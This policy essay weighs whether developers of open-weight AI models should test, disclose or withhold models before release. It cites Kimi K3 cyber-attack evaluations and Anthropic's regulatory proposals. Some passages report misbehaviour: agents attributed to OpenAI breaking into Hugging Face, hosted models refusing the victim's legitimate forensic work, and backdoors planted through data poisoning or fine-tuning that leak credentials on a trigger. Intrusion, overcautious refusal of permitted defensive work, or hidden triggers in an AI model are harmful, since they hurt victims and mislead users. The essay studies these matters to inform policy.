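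A company could test a model, disclose the results, and release it even if it were dangerous. If the weights were open, the public might first learn of the danger on the day of release, after which the weights could not be recalled.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the detailed version of Amodei's proposal as its Advanced AI Framework. Large developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a system card (a report on one model's tests and safety findings) with each significantly more capable release, and a report on their overall risk every six months. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company.

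Amodei also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release when a model fails. He would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Anthropic's framework offers legislators the options of letting an agency fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. OpenAI asked for less in its own proposal that month, in which the evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI wanted Congress to require "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which would presumably block some releases.

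Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, an evaluator who finds a severe enough danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release. This puts the burden of proof on the government, so a developer could release a model if the evidence was inconclusive. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to satisfy the regulator before an airliner can carry passengers.

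Timing is a bigger problem for open weights. Under both the framework and the bill, evaluators examine a company and its models periodically, but neither clearly requires every release to wait for a completed review. A company could publish a model's weights between reviews. If the evaluator then found the danger and the judge agreed, the order would still come too late to recover the copies. To satisfy the argument from irreversibility, a law would have to make the developer of an open-weight model wait for the evaluator's findings before publishing. In his July statement, Amodei calls for testing before release but doesn't explain what should happen if a model fails.

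None of these proposals explicitly requires developers to align their models. The June framework requires a developer to show how it has reduced each risk, but the developer of a hosted model could do much of that with filters around the model. In July, Amodei asked for alignment tests, which would reveal a badly behaved model but would not require anyone to fix it.

Amodei moved closer to this position in the autumn, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one way to do this, a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer could not advance it further or deploy it without evidence of specific safety properties. In November, Amodei proposed that regulators be able to block training or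 deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. A developer would have to do alignment work to pass such a checkpoint, though much depends on which properties it must demonstrate.

Interpretability has a fairly small role in these proposals, even though the company does a lot of it. Amodei does not make it a condition of release. He thinks being able to look inside a model affects whether people can control it, and he names interpretability as one of four priorities for the time that a slower pace would give developers, along with alignment, testing and better day-to-day operations.

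Özcan and her colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object that each developer of open-weight models decides alone whether its model is safe to publish. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, then judged that the model would not add substantial danger. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models may have been safe too, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' judgment.

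Özcan and colleagues want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Evaluators would decide whether a model is safe to release under current conditions or what further safeguards it would need. This implies that a developer should withhold a model that no available safeguard can make safe, although they do not state this as an outright rule. They also urge developers to put as much effort into making open models safe as into releasing them, while conceding that all current techniques have problems.

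| Proposal | Test | Disclose results | Align | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Yes, for four risks | Yes, in system cards and six-monthly reports | Indirectly, by showing how it reduced each risk | Yes, through an agency or a court |
| Amodei's statement for Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, before release, including for alignment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
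| Essays by Amodei, September and November 2026 | Yes, by an agency or licensed outsiders | Outside evaluators could publish their findings | Close to it: safeguards must keep up with capabilities | Yes, and regulators could also block training |
| Özcan and colleagues | Yes, against a shared standard | Implied by their criticism of unpublished evaluations | Urged, but with no fixed minimum | Implied when nothing can make the model safe |

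Some critics want developers to have a broader duty to withhold models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for what it is trying to build. If he is right, there could be future models that pass every test Amodei proposes and still should not be released.

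### Whether the rules would entrench large firms

Sacks describes Amodei's strategy as regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that it can afford to follow but startups and open-source developers can't. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's further argument that a regulator would resemble the DMV, the American office where drivers wait for their licences. Companies would have to wait for approval of their models, and American ones would fall behind Chinese competitors that didn't. Sacks thinks Amodei opposes distributing advanced AI because it is so powerful, but he sees that power as a reason not to centralise it.

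Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. The June framework would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with two hundred customers and a modest budget would have no new duties.

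But the exemption weakens the safety argument. The framework would exempt a company that earns $50 million a year, spends $400 million on research, trains a very capable model and publishes the weights, however dangerous the model. Amodei's July statement instead exempts less capable models, so this company would have to test. For a small company with a powerful open model, a rule based on size gives Sacks what he wants but reduces safety, while a rule based on capability burdens the kind of competitor he is worried about.

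The argument for a duty before release supports the rule based on capability, because the harm someone could do with a downloaded model does not depend on the developer's revenue. Public money could make that rule fairer to small developers. Anthropic already suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, to keep them independent of the companies they examine, and the same funds could pay for testing a small company's model.

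Kahn answers the claim that regulation destroys competition by pointing to other industries. San Francisco has food-safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. He concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the public is still better off with them. The comparison helps against the general claim, but it helps less for foundation models, because opening a restaurant doesn't take hundreds of millions of dollars, and a modest extra cost could matter more in an industry that few companies can enter.

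Sacks is right that prior testing would cause some delay. Anthropic's framework largely avoids a queue because developers don't need permission before each release, but for the same reason it could miss a dangerous open model. Lawmakers can shorten the wait by exempting weaker models and paying for enough evaluators, but they can't eliminate it if the results must come before the weights are public. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate at least against biological weapons.

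Anthropic stands to gain if rules make life harder for its rivals. That is a reason to check its proposals carefully and to keep it from setting the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong. Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks Anthropic is right to base exemptions for smaller developers on capability, but that AI companies should not decide alone where the thresholds go. Amodei at least agrees that outsiders must be involved. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports his warning that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

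### Where the threshold lies and who tests

In June, it was fair to object that nobody had settled who should decide whether a model must be withdrawn or what evidence should trigger that decision. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country had no clear answer to either question. Proposals have since become much more specific.

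Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. These numbers will look arbitrary to many people, as legal limits often do. The bill also excludes many harms. For example, a model that gives thousands of patients slightly wrong doses would probably not qualify, because it would not cause harm in any of those three ways.

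The bill's figures do not settle how likely the harm must be. Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack. Anthropic's framework refers to a "significant risk" of catastrophe, but judges might disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is significant. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents when they set such limits, but AI evaluators have few comparable disasters to learn from, so even an agreed number would be hard to apply.

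Several proposals also address who would test the models. Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as this did not compromise their independence. In November Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed outside organisations do the testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another plan, for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

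Most of these evaluators do not exist yet. Anthropic admits that the market for them is not mature, but its framework would have developers start using one within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic also expects some companies to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in the most serious cases. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in OpenAI's June proposal, since most of what would make the system work still had to be built, much of it by policymakers.

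Fixing every detail in a statute now might make things worse. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly seen this problem with its own safety policy. When a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, those that turn out to matter little can take up nearly all its effort, while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. His framework would therefore have an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers. This flexibility gives officials more discretion, which Anthropic's bill limits by barring any other federal department or agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after what happened to it in June.

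These gaps are a good reason to be cautious about giving anyone the power to block a release, but a much weaker reason for a developer not to test. A developer can test whether a model helps with pathogens or cyberattacks before anyone has agreed how much help is too much. A legal threshold also would not settle all of a developer's responsibility. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's proposal, companies could still be sued even if they followed the new safety rules. Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a powerful open-weight model that later enables a large attack, so developers cannot yet be sure how much testing a court would expect.

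## The case against making open release depend on the developer's guarantees

Amodei called for mandatory tests on 27 July in response to an open letter that technology companies had published three days earlier. The companies want governments to leave open-weight models largely unrestricted, even though they accept the fact he relies on most, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

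A developer can test a model and report what it found, but a guarantee is a promise about what the model will do later, including in versions that other people have altered. No developer can honestly promise that about weights anyone can download, so a law requiring a guarantee would amount to a ban on publishing them. People who defend open release can therefore reject guarantees and still accept testing.

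### What the July letter concedes and claims

Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face. The Indian Express names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as its author. In August, Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 250 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign.

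The signatories did not all agree about open models. OpenAI had been warning against distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, though it acknowledges that unlawful copying from closed models is a real concern. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI still signed the letter, which suggests that it doesn't commit its signatories to much.

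The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that altered versions of a published model are hard to trace and reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, citing competition, defence and outside scrutiny.

They argue that open models increase competition because a startup or a university can build on one without training its own or paying for the most advanced closed model for every task. Customers who hold the weights can't become locked into one supplier, and companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications also have to compete for those customers. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with most of this and writes that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The two sides therefore mostly agree on the economic benefits, but those benefits don't settle what a developer should do before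 release.

The signatories argue that defenders of computer systems need models of similar ability to the advanced AI that attackers already use. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, because intruders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders never see. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, one company's failure affects many people.

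They ask policymakers to pay for computing power and shared evaluation tools and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not oppose testing, and they list rigorous evaluation and red teaming (adversarial testing) among the things that openness allows. But they want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and they don't explain what counts as a demonstration. If a laboratory test in which a model gives useful help with a pathogen is enough, their position is close to Amodei's. If someone must first suffer the harm, the protection will come after the weights are public.

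NTIA, an American agency, took a similar wait-for-evidence position two years earlier. President Biden asked for advice on open weights in October 2023, and the agency reported in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. It judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the dangers people already face from other technology. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

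NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to restrict access if they grew. Its plan included tracking how long open models took to match closed ones and, where appropriate, compelling developers to submit to audits. It admitted that, under this approach, evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it. NTIA was writing about the models of 2024, so its finding on the evidence is dated. Governments have since done some of the monitoring it recommended, and the results bear directly on the letter's claims.

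### What outsiders can do with the weights

Someone who uses a hosted model sees only its answers, but a researcher who has the weights can record the model's internal activations, retrain it, try to remove its safeguards, and run exactly the same version a year later. Most interpretability work depends on such access. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is on Microsoft's list of signatories. If developers had to guarantee their models before publishing them, outsiders would have fewer capable models to study, and methods for making open models safer might improve more slowly.

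Outside testers have found faults in open models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, gathers several examples. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used common jailbreaks, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the subject had nothing to do with the code.

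These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, but they support the letter only in part. Testers can also look for such faults by sending requests to a hosted model. Finding a fault also doesn't fix the copies people already have, even if an outsider retrains the model and publishes a better version.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and improve, but nobody can read billions of weights line by line as a programmer reads software. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute considers it very hard, perhaps impossible, to verify that an open-weight model has no backdoor. It also says there is no public evidence that any state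 has planted one in a Chinese model. Researchers can examine public weights, but with current methods even a careful examination may miss important problems.

Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. In 2024, NTIA described a middle course in which a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. This would allow much of the research the letter's signatories want, but the developer usually chooses the researchers and may not choose its harshest critics. The safety argument for openness is therefore a good argument for independent access but a weaker one for letting anyone download an untested model.

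### Hugging Face and the models that refused to help

The signatories had a recent example of defenders needing an open model. Eight days before their letter, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the company's investigation of the July break-in, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

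Its staff first sent this material to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The requests were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because the guardrails couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from one carrying it out. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. With AI's help, it finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company's systems.

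Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Refusals can clearly do harm, and here they harmed the victim of an attack. A developer that had to guarantee that nobody would misuse its model would presumably train it to refuse even more. But Hugging Face needed a capable model on its own hardware, and GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful if Z.ai had spent a month testing it for cyber and biological dangers first.

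Closed developers could also offer less restricted models to defenders they trust. Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Such programmes are less help to an organisation that discovers a break-in and has never applied than to one that joined in advance. They also don't keep the evidence on the victim's own machines. Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for legitimate professional uses, including sensitive data analysis and authorised security testing.

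Attackers value the same freedom. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. We can't tell from that finding or the Hugging Face episode which side gains more overall.

The balance may also differ between dangers. The letter's argument about defence covers cybersecurity but not biology. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and his main example is the slow defence against biological weapons. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help an engineer write a patch, which the program's maker can send to users within days. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, test, manufacture and distribute, as Amodei illustrates with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

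If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would leave the defenders years behind. He does not claim to have proved it, and wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show how much help a model gives with a pathogen but not how fast a country could produce a vaccine, so part of the disagreement would remain after the best possible tests. Still, the letter's reasoning is much safer to apply to a model good at finding software flaws and poor at virology than to one good at both.

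### Kimi K3 and the argument from unbound rivals

Many defenders of open release make a more practical argument. Suppose American law makes a developer wait for an evaluator's findings before publishing a model, and meanwhile a Chinese company publishes one that is just as capable. Anyone planning an attack will download the Chinese model, so the wait makes the world no safer, and the American developer loses customers to a competitor that did no testing.

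This is right only if the rival's model is roughly as capable as the one the law holds back. Kimi K3 seemed at first to meet that condition. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July and published the weights later that month. On popular benchmarks it scored close to the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

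British and American government testers found a much larger gap in the abilities that matter for a cyberattack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

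The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than their willingness to carry out an attack.

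Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't prove that the model could get through a well-run company's defences.

When Moonshot published the weights, it added to what attackers could do, but it did not give them the cyber abilities of the best American models. An American company would have given them those abilities if it had published one of the leading closed models that month. A duty to hold such a model back would have kept attackers from getting abilities that no rival was offering.

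How long the duty would keep making a difference depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI has made several estimates of this gap, and its *Open-weight models* includes one from October for cyber abilities. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave a rougher judgement when Kimi K3 appeared.

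| Source and date | What it compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on general tests | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
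| Interconnects, July 2026 | Overall performance, as one expert judged it | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |

Estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, while Epoch AI has raised its estimate of the general lag from three months to four. Because the rows use different tests, a difference of a month or two between them probably means little. Kimi K3 comes close to the leaders on general benchmarks but remains well behind them at hacking, so the cyber figures are the better guide to cyber risk.

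In four to seven months, software makers can fix many of the flaws that a leading closed model has found, but this head start is temporary. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A duty on the leading developers therefore only delays the day when anyone can download a given ability, unless the developers trailing them accept a similar duty.

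### Models that are no better than the Chinese ones

Most open models are far from the frontier, and for them the argument from rivals is stronger. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models, according to figures the Manhattan Institute cites. People had used Alibaba's Qwen models to build more than 151,000 other models on the site. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese labs handled more than 45% of weekly volume by April 2026.

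These numbers are only indicators of use. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can run open models on any suitable machine, so no single source covers them all. The paper also shows how many companies an American rule would miss. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing powerful models in 2025. That December, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, then the best-placed American open model, on a public leaderboard where users compare answers. The rankings can be manipulated, but such a broad lead is probably not an accident.

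Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to keep releasing open models. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A company without spare capacity can still spread its model by letting others run it.

A law that makes an American startup prove its model safe will do almost nothing to stop attackers if the model is no more dangerous than the free Chinese ones. The law might also push businesses towards worse models. Hedlin argues that the safety risks would grow if the United States abandoned open weights, because less safe Chinese models would spread through other countries. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to be open to hijacking than agents built on two American closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss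 resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in that study.

The comparison with gpt-oss supports publishing American models, but it also supports doing safety work first. OpenAI trained and tested gpt-oss carefully before releasing the weights. If a developer rushed out an American model to keep up with China, it might be no safer than the model it was meant to replace.

The argument from rivals also applies only to harms that an attacker could commit with somebody else's model. A clinic that downloads an American model and gets wrong doses from it would have been better off if the developer had found the fault before release, whatever Chinese companies do. Much alignment work similarly protects the people who chose to use the model.

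### Whether the rivals will stay unbound

Chinese developers have become more cautious since the summer. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. In December DeepSeek set safety conditions for publishing its most capable models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports.

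In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models but is choosing not to for now. Xi Jinping had encouraged open source in a July speech, and Webster notes that some observers thought this settled the matter, although Xi's next point was a call for security and control.

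Relying too heavily on this restraint would be a mistake. Apart from the draft ban, most of it is voluntary, and much of what is known about it comes from the companies. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk. Beijing may also want to keep its best cyber tools for itself. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, says Chinese officials increasingly regard these abilities as strategic assets. Even so, by December it was no longer reasonable to say, as it had been in July, that Chinese companies would publish whatever they built.

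An agreement between the United States and China would answer the argument from rivals more fully. Amodei's hope that China would cooperate against biological weapons rests on China's interest in preventing them. Hedlin adds that if the United States proposed safety rules for open-weight models without having any advanced ones of its own, China might suspect a plan to cripple its industry. If both countries published such models, both would give something up by accepting the rules.

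He therefore wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. A developer would have to do the safety work to collect the money. This is odd for a proposal meant to promote open weights, because it would reward much the same work that Amodei wants the law to require.

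Export controls are a poor substitute for an agreement. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recalls how quickly they worked on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. The controls covered foreign users, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls worked because the weights were on Anthropic's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies, and Khawam thinks controls can help only at the right chokepoints.

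Amodei prefers to restrict the supply of advanced chips, which China needs to train stronger models. He also wants to stop large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies get more from the chips they have. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Restricting chips and distillation could weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but it can't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

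It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US must be before it can slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian was writing about slowing all AI development, a far greater sacrifice than testing, but the criticism applies here too. If every lead is considered too small, people can cite competition with China to defeat any rule, whatever the evidence.

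By the estimates above, a month of testing would use up perhaps a quarter of a four-month lead. A company with a leading closed model can usually accept that delay, particularly if the test might reveal that the model can break into half of its targets. An American company that publishes weights has no such lead over its Chinese rivals, and it could lose a good part of its market by waiting a month. Lawmakers could address this complaint by requiring the full tests only for models that are more capable, in some dangerous respect, than anything the public can already download.

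### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

The leading American labs want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them work together on security threats without breaking competition law. The Manhattan Institute suggests offering it only to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent evaluation of its risks.

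The institute complains mainly that American companies publish open models irregularly, so people who build products can't plan around the next one. The labs hold back even their older models, partly because they fear competitors will distil them. Regular releases would give businesses an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. Since any company with servers can host an open model, competition among hosts would also push prices down towards the cost of computing.

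This proposal comes from people who want more open models, but it still makes their release conditional. The condition is an evaluator's finding about the model as it stands, which a developer can obtain, rather than a promise about everything strangers may do with the model later. Amodei and the letter's signatories could probably both accept such a condition, although they would disagree about how strict it should be.

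However, a fixed schedule could pressure the evaluators. If a model failed its evaluation shortly before its release date, the lab would have to break its commitment or publish something weaker. The bargain would also leave out any developer that didn't want the antitrust protection, including a startup with a powerful model and no interest in cooperating with its rivals.

The institute admits that it has a narrow range of models in mind, which must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the labs' best work. As Chinese models improve, American ones will have to be more capable to compete, and that will make them harder to approve as safe. The easiest candidates are models that were at the frontier six months or a year earlier. The labs already know a good deal about how these behave, and publishing them would add less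 to what an attacker can already download.

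## The case for dividing the duties among developers, adapters and deployers

Amodei and the Manhattan Institute disagree about how freely companies should publish weights, but both focus on the developer's decision to release. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web-publishing software Drupal, complains that the debate often treats this decision as the only one that matters. In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es, he argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls.

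If a coding assistant writes a command that would delete a company's database, the permissions people have given the assistant determine whether the command runs. Buytaert would therefore hold developers responsible for training, testing and release, companies that build products responsible for what the model can access and which actions need a person's approval, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. Several of them may share responsibility for one accident if each had a chance to prevent it.

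Drupal works similarly. Anyone can use its code to run a fraudulent website, and Buytaert doesn't blame the project for that. But the project controls how it handles security flaws. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

Buytaert once wanted software regulators to work like the FDA, which approves drugs in the United States. He now prefers rules like those for cars, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a foundation model has too many uses for that. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The bar example is awkward for open-weight models, because a bartender can see the customer but a developer never meets most of the people who download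 its model.

A rule based on control could also give developers a reason to give up control, since a company that publishes weights might seem to owe less than one that hosts its model. Buytaert avoids this by counting the release itself as a choice. He would let a government block a release on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually.

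### One model's path to a clinic

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides the work in more detail, listing 15 safety measures and the parties that should carry them out. The organisation, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, drew on a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. Although the scheme is designed to spread the work, developers are among the main actors for 12 of the measures, compared with six for deployers, five for hosting sites and one for adapters.

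Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general model. A small firm fine-tunes the model to summarise medical consultations and uploads its version to a hosting site. A clinic downloads that version and connects it to patient records.

The developer can examine the training data, which it may never show anyone else, and remove dangerous material before training. It can test whether outsiders could strip the model's safeguards, and it can offer hosted access for a while before publishing the weights. It can't test the model on the clinic's notes, which it has never seen. Along with the weights, it should pass on the model's intended uses, known limits and test results, and advice on building with it safely. Partnership on AI also suggests that developers supply tools such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that helps other companies filter risky answers.

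The firm that fine-tunes the model can compare its behaviour before and after. It should repeat the developer's safety tests, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals. It should also check the new skill on difficult cases, such as a consultation in which the doctor changes a dose halfway through. To do this properly, it needs the developer's test methods as well as the scores. The clinic then needs to know what the firm changed, what data it used and which of the developer's results no longer apply. Partnership on AI treats adapters as main actors only for use-specific safety measures, though it thinks they may need closer attention from policymakers. They probably do, since nobody else knows what they did to the model.

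The hosting site can scan files for malicious code, ask for proper documentation and remove models built for abuse. If it also runs models for its users, it can monitor how they use them there, though not how they use copies they download. Partnership on AI considers having sites review documentation before accepting a model, but warns that this could turn a neutral host into a publisher and hinder developers who release new versions often. At a minimum, the host should tell the clinic where the model came from.

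The clinic has the notes and knows what a mistake could do to a patient. It can run the model on past consultations, compare the summaries with what its doctors wrote, and require a doctor to approve each new summary. When it finds a fault, it should tell the firm and the developer, who may be able to correct the next version.

Microsoft and Nvidia have published joint guidance on the safeguards that organisations like this clinic must supply themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that a closed model frequently comes with its provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while an open one often comes as files alone. The clinic would need its own filters for requests and answers, access restrictions, limits on how fast people can send requests, and human oversight. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend these controls outside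 the model partly because an organisation can update them faster than anyone can retrain a model and redistribute its weights.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can show that a file matches the one its developer published. If there is no signature, the organisation should record that as an open risk.

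Testing a model's behaviour can't replace checking the developer's signature on its file. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the researchers ran the model through a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. A clinic could test such a model for weeks without producing the trigger. A signature check would detect changes made to the file after publication, but not a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed it.

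### What model cards leave out

Most of the information in this example would be in a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits and accompanies it on the hosting site. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy.

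Three-quarters of the models had safety-specific fields in their documentation. But Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often give only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests behind the warning, the failures that testers saw or the conditions that made the model less safe. The firm in the example couldn't repeat a safety test without a description of it.

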